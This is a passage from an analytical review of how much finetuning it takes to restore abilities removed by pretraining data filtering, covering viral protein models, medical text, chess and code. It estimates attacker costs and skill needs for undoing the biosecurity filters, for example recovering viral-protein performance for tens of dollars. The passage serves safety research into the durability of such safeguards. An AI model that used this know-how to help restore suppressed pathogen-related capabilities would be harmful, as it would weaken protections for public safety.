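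The deficit grows with model size because larger unfiltered models get much better at viral proteins, while larger filtered models improve less. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered models at ranking viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins. The deficit also grew during training. For the 650-million-parameter model with the broader filter, it rose from 0.058 to 0.147 nats between the first saved checkpoint and the last. The chess models' gap in escaping check also widened as they improved at everything else.

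The Retroviridae, the virus family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss in the largest model. The unfiltered model had a much lower loss on this family's proteins (1.05 nats) than on those of any other viral family (1.64 for the next best), so filtering had more ability to remove. The Retroviridae were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering made the model worse at ranking mutations.

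The average deficit is therefore a poor guide to how much filtering protects against any particular virus. At 650 million parameters, pathogens on official biosecurity control lists made up about 15% of the viral test sequences but accounted for less than 6% of the total increase in loss. The type of model may be partly responsible, because Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model that is relatively weak on viral proteins. Filtering might reduce performance more in a model that handles them better.

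### Restoring the viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues finetuned the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. Matching the loss on viral proteins was most expensive at 3 billion parameters, where it took 12–20 chip-hours, or $47–79. At 650 million parameters, it cost about $15. At the largest size, restoring the ability to rank mutations cost roughly a third as much as matching the loss.

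The recovery was nearly complete. By the end of finetuning, each model scored at most 0.05 below its unfiltered counterpart on at least 43 of the 45 sets of viral mutations, and the largest remaining shortfall was 0.136. Maiwald and colleagues then trained the restored and unfiltered versions of the largest model on laboratory measurements of mutations. The two versions scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins left out of this training, so the restored model was an equally good basis for further training.

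Finetuning on viral proteins made the models slightly worse at other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011–0.026 nats, a larger change than the filtering had caused. Finetuning on the original mixture might avoid this, but Maiwald and colleagues finetuned only on viral proteins.

Restoring the protein models is cheap mainly because the models are small and the missing data is limited, so the low price doesn't mean that they relearned quickly. The largest model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens of viral proteins, or 0.25–0.42% of the number used in pretraining. But viral proteins are a small part of the pretraining data. If they are of average length, the unfiltered model trained on about 2.8 billion tokens of them, counting repeats, so the filtered model needed between a quarter and a half as much. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia models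 needed a similarly large share of the biology text they had missed.

Neither project measured how much finetuning on the original distribution it would take to restore the lost ability, or how much training an untrained model would need to reach the same level. The comparison with 2.8 billion tokens is only a substitute for the second figure, because the unfiltered model may have reached its final level on viral proteins before training ended.

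Both projects also left open whether the models could help anyone cause harm. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and a model can answer its questions without being able to guide anyone through laboratory work. Maiwald and colleagues note that there is not yet a benchmark for translating scores like theirs into biological risk. They trained only one model per combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

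### Access to data and skill

Neither cost estimate includes finding and preparing the finetuning data, which O'Brien and colleagues argue may be the real obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP tests and their accompanying text collections cost more than $200,000 to make, so they infer that good finetuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Collecting truly dangerous material could be harder still. Their experiment partly supports this argument, since well-chosen papers raised the scores more than documents from the filter did.

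However, the $200,000 is a weak basis for an estimate, because it also paid for writing the test questions and covered subjects other than biology. More importantly, only the first person to assemble a dataset has to pay for it. If that person publishes it or someone steals it, others can get it for almost nothing.

Data are hardly an obstacle for protein models today. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding sequences because most of the relevant ones are already public. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, cost about $1 million, while the data behind it had cost about $12 billion. That original cost mattered little to AlphaFold 2's developers because scientists had already published the data.

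Restricting data that are not yet public looks more promising. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data of 650-million-parameter models, the models became worse mainly at those families, and training on the remaining viruses did not make up for the missing ones. A model would therefore probably stay weak at a newly studied family if that family's data remained restricted.

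Training the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins restored little of what the filter had removed. The model's score on viral mutations did rise 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, and the gap between the two narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091. Most of the gain therefore came from practice at ranking mutations, which helped both models.

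Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle to finetuning. In a trial by Righetti and colleagues, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to finetune an open genome model on withheld data in one weekend, for about $760. The trial doesn't show that a complete beginner could do the same, and Maiwald and colleagues caution that some attackers may not be able to finetune a language model. But a safeguard that relies on finetuning being difficult will weaken as coding agents improve. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also reports that finetuning can rapidly restore excluded knowledge in some cases.

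The argument from data once also held that anyone who already has the dangerous material gains little from a model that has learned it. O'Brien leaned towards this view in 2025 but has since abandoned it, noting that AI agents greatly help even people who can already code. If the same is true in biology, a person with the right data would still have good reason to restore the model's suppressed ability. The cost of assembling such data is still unknown, and O'Brien and colleagues say that the link between the effort spent on a dataset and its effect in finetuning is poorly understood.

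## How model size and the finetuning mixture change the cost

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models need a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models need a larger share, and they call this contrary to the earlier finding. Most of the conflict goes away when both results are put in the same unit and adjusted for how much pretraining each model had.

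### One result in three units

After document filtering in *DETER*, the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed 0.13 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model on such papers. The largest, with 1,030 million parameters, needed 0.10 million. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained every model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 2.3 billion tokens for the smallest and 20.6 billion for the largest. The number of tokens needed therefore fell by about a quarter, but as a share of pretraining it fell about twelvefold, from 0.0058% to 0.00049%.

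Compute moved in the opposite direction. The usual estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations, is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

This gives 8.8 × 10¹³ operations for the smallest model and 6.2 × 10¹⁴ for the largest, about seven times as many. The same two results could therefore support a claim that the largest model is twelve times easier to restore or seven times harder, depending on the measure. The other methods in the same experiments show a similar disagreement between measures. The table gives the largest model's figure as a multiple of the smallest model's.

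| Method | Tokens | Share of pretraining | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.8 | 0.08 | 7 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 0.9 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Token filtering | 1.4 | 0.16 | 13 |
| Document filtering and active suppression | 5.4 | 0.59 | 49 |

The largest model had a stricter token filter and weaker active suppression than the others, so the last two rows are less exact. Even with active suppression, where the number of tokens rose fivefold, it fell as a share of pretraining.

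The pretraining budget grew ninefold between these two sizes, which accounts for most of the twelvefold fall. The rest comes from the drop from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens. That drop is smaller than one finetuning step, so it is safest to assume that the number of tokens hardly changed.

More generally, suppose the number of finetuning tokens needed to restore the ability scales as *N*ᵃ, where *N* is the number of parameters and *a* is between 0 and 1. If the pretraining budget is proportional to *N*, the finetuning tokens as a share of that budget scale as *N*ᵃ⁻¹, so the share falls as models get larger. If every model has the same budget, the share scales as *N*ᵃ and rises with size, even though the number of finetuning tokens is the same in both cases.

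The compute in these experiments is tiny at both model sizes. The two document-filtered models need about a quarter of a second and two seconds of training on an H100, a common AI chip, at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume.

### The protein models in tokens

Maiwald and colleagues pretrained each protein model on about 315 billion tokens, whatever its size, and reported recovery in units of compute. The table converts that compute to tokens by dividing it by the compute per token. It covers the broader filter and the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover, which come from viruses that infect bacteria and from unclassified viruses. The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

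| Parameters | Tokens to match the unfiltered model | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.13 billion | Under 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

The number of tokens clearly rises up to 650 million parameters, but may not rise after that. The paper notes that the compute ranges for the two largest models don't overlap, but their token ranges do, because the larger model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token. For ranking mutations, converting compute to tokens gives 0.13–0.26 billion tokens at 650 million parameters and 0.26–0.39 billion at 3 billion, so the number did rise for that task, though perhaps only slightly.

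From 150 million to 3 billion parameters, model size grew twentyfold and the tokens needed grew two- to fivefold. If the pretraining budget had also grown twentyfold, their share of that budget would have fallen to between a tenth and a quarter of its starting value, as in the language models. This assumes that longer pretraining wouldn't change the number of tokens needed, which is doubtful because filtering's effect was still growing when training stopped. Still, the difference in budgets is large enough to reverse the trend by itself.

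### A target that rises with size

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models improved faster per finetuning step, but filtering had also left them further behind the unfiltered models they had to match. Contrary to the team's expectation, the larger models did not recover from fewer tokens. The gap did not grow between Glarou and Jaggi's two largest models, where document filtering raised the loss on medical papers by 0.23 nats at 521 million parameters and 0.21 at 1,030 million. This may be why the number of finetuning tokens needed to recover barely changed.

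Larger models need fewer tokens if the target is the same for every size, as in chess. After pretraining on similar amounts of data, the 64-million-parameter chess model needed about a third as many tokens as the 9.7-million-parameter one. Marosi and Antal also compared models of different sizes at the same logit distance, across chess, web text and SMILES. For each tenfold increase in size, the number of tokens needed relative to training from initialization fell by nearly half (0.28 powers of ten).

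For astronomy, Rust and Chinese, the target was to close half of the gap to an unfiltered model of the same size, so the target rose with model size. With this target, size had no detectable effect on the cost. The fitted change was 0.02 powers of ten per tenfold increase in size, with a standard error of 0.11, so the true effect of a tenfold increase could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about three quarters. The fit to these small models predicted a cost of 1.9–11.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. The measured cost for Rust, 2.1%, is just inside that range.

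The size of the gap can't fully explain how much finetuning a model needs to recover, though. What the model is missing evidently matters too. In the 650-million-parameter protein model, filtering did the most damage on proteins from viruses that infect humans, yet performance on these recovered by the first test, after no more than about a seventh of the finetuning needed for the slowest group. Similarly, active suppression raised the loss on medical papers by 11.1 nats at 521 million parameters and by only 8.0 at 1,030 million, but the larger model needed more finetuning.

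As models grow, the number of tokens needed for a full match stays roughly constant for document-filtered medical models but rises for protein models and actively suppressed models. The cause of this difference is uncertain because nobody has varied model size with both fixed and growing budgets on the same data. Compute rose with size in all of these cases, and even in chess it roughly doubled.

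Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the number of finetuning tokens needed stopped rising with model size, restoring the ability in a protein model a hundred times larger than their largest would cost about $5,000–8,000. If it kept rising, the cost could be several times higher. Such costs might deter a hobbyist but would hardly deter an organized group.

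### The 2021 scaling law for transfer

Hernandez and colleagues had proposed a formula for the benefit of pretraining five years before most of these experiments:

*D*ₜ = *k* × *D*ᶠ^α × *N*^β

Here *D*ᶠ is the amount of finetuning data and *N* is the number of parameters. *D*ₜ, the "effective data transferred", is the additional data an untrained model of the same size would need to match the finetuned model. For models that moved from English text to Python code, the fitted values were α = 0.18 and β = 0.38, with *k* = 19,000 when data are counted in characters.

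With these values, a tenfold larger model gets 2.4 times as much benefit from pretraining at the same amount of finetuning data. If *N* grows tenfold, *D*ᶠ can shrink by a factor of 10^(0.38/0.18), or about 130, without changing *D*ₜ. The formula predicts that larger models need far less finetuning data to reach a fixed level, as long as that data is a small part of what an untrained model would need.

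In the chess results, a model 6.6 times larger also needed fewer tokens to recover, but it needed about a third as many, when the prediction was about one-fiftieth. Part of this gap may be a measurement artefact, because the larger model recovered in only two or three steps and the measurement can't resolve much less than that.

For Rust in the 7-billion-parameter model, the benefit of pretraining declined as predicted as the finetuning data grew, but not by the amount fitted on Python. Closing nine tenths of the gap took 36 times as much finetuning data as closing half of it. Over that range, the ratio of *D*ₜ to *D*ᶠ fell from 47 to 6.6, a factor of about 7, whereas the Python exponents would give a factor of 19. Numbers fitted to one pair of datasets therefore don't carry over to others.

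More seriously, the formula omits the length of pretraining. It gives the same result for an early and a late checkpoint of a chess model, although the late one relearned with far less data.

Larger protein models needed more tokens, but this doesn't contradict the results of Hernandez and colleagues, who compared pretrained models with models that had seen only Python. The unfiltered protein models had also learned from non-viral proteins, so the target already included much of the benefit that the formula measures.

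### From the missing material to the original mixture

If a model recovers after *D* tokens from the missing domain alone, and that domain makes up a fraction *p* of the original mixture, it has to train on

*D*/*p*

tokens of the mixture. With medical text at 5%, the 0.10 million tokens that the largest document-filtered model needed become 2 million. At the batch size Glarou and Jaggi used, this is 49 steps instead of two or three, but still only 0.01% of pretraining. The 5% is a round figure. The most medical 5% of their corpus contained only about half of the medical documents, so the true share is probably nearer 9%, which would give 1.1 million tokens.

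| Suppressed ability | Domain tokens needed | Natural share | Tokens of the original mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers, document filtering | 0.10 million | 5% (assumed) | 2 million |
| Medical papers, active suppression | 2.09 million | 5% (assumed) | 42 million |
| Wikipedia biology, weak filter | 85 million | 3.7% | 2.3 billion |
| Viral proteins, 3 billion parameters | 0.8–1.3 billion | 0.9% | 90–150 billion |

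The conversion matters most for the protein models. On the original mixture, the largest one would need 28–47% of its pretraining tokens instead of under 0.5%, which would cost roughly $5,000–9,000. A developer who simply resumes training on the full dataset would therefore recover the ability slowly.

All of these conversions assume that a model learns as much from a token in the missing domain whether the rest of the finetuning data is similar or unrelated. No experiment has finetuned the same filtered model on both kinds of data, so this assumption has been tested only indirectly.

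The best estimate comes from chess. Marosi and Antal sometimes returned only some of the replies to check, which dilutes the missing material in much the same way. If the assumption held, returning a tenth of the replies would take ten times as many tokens, but their results imply a larger increase. In models with 9.7 million parameters, training on a tenth of the replies lowers competence by 1.07 log odds on average. Each unit of lost surplus multiplies the tokens needed for relearning by about 13, which gives a factor of 13^1.07, or about 16. At 64 million parameters, the loss is 1.32 log odds and the factor is about 30. The models would therefore need 1.6 to 3 times as many replies when the replies are rarer. The estimate applies only to a model that still has a surplus at the lower density, because a model without one first has to improve at everything else.

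For small amounts of finetuning, the estimate could instead be too high. A model that recovers in two or three steps may be limited by the number of updates rather than the amount of data. In one such chess run, a quarter-size batch reduced the tokens needed, but in runs of at least 25 steps, Marosi and Antal found that it took 1.1–1.65 times as many. The medical models also recover in two or three steps, so on the original mixture they might match the unfiltered model well before 2 million tokens.

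The Rust experiment used the unfiltered text itself. The 7-billion-parameter model closed half of its gap in about 36 steps, each with fewer than 600 tokens of Rust on average. Evidently an ability can return quickly, at least by this measure, even when its domain is very rare in the finetuning data. But the conversion can't be reversed here to estimate the number of steps needed on pure Rust. The 36 steps contained only about 21,000 tokens of Rust in total, roughly half of one batch in the medical experiments, and half a step on pure Rust would surely not have the same effect as 36 steps on the mixture.

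Shilov and colleagues' experiment with an even mix of biology and other Wikipedia text can't test the conversion, because they tried no other proportions.

The unrelated text in the original mixture should also help protect the model's other abilities. At 521 million parameters, finetuning on medical papers alone raised the document-filtered model's excess loss on general questions from 0.06 to 0.15 nats by the time that model matched the unfiltered one on the papers. The actively suppressed model's excess loss rose from 0.28 to 0.71 nats.

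### Settings that change the reported cost

Rathi and Radford tried several learning rates on each model and kept the one that restored medical performance fastest, as did Glarou and Jaggi. Maiwald and colleagues used a single finetuning rate, an eighth of the peak pretraining rate, for every model size. The amounts of finetuning they report are therefore upper limits on what a careful attacker would need, and some of the increase with model size may be only because the rate suited the smaller models better.

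The number of finetuning tokens needed to recover the ability also depends on the optimizer. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained and finetuned models with either Adam or Muon, a newer optimizer. After document filtering, the 113-million-parameter model needed 0.27 million tokens with Adam, about twice as many as with Muon. The 224-million-parameter model needed 0.19 million with Adam and 0.12 million with Muon.

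Comparisons within one study seem more reliable than the absolute numbers. Marosi and Antal repeated some of their chess runs with a third of the learning rate, different batch sizes, or both. Each unit of surplus still lowered the number of tokens needed by 0.86–1.29 powers of ten, compared with 1.03 at the standard settings. In all these runs, the scrambled rule took 11.0–12.7 times as many tokens as the true one.

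Counting the tokens used to restore the optimizer's running averages can hide a size trend. In chess, restoring them took 6.6 million tokens. Adding that to the 0.9 million the smaller model needed and the 0.3 million the larger one needed gives 7.5 and 6.9 million, so a threefold difference shrinks to less than 10%. An attacker may not need to restore the averages at all. Glarou and Jaggi started finetuning with fresh averages, and the models trained with Muon recovered fastest with no warm-up.

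The recovery level has at least as large an effect. For Rust, closing nine tenths of the gap instead of half made the finetuning needed, relative to training from initialization, about six times as large. The choice of test also matters, because the twelvefold fall in the share of pretraining applies only to predicting medical papers. It is still unknown how model size affects the finetuning needed to restore the medical knowledge itself.
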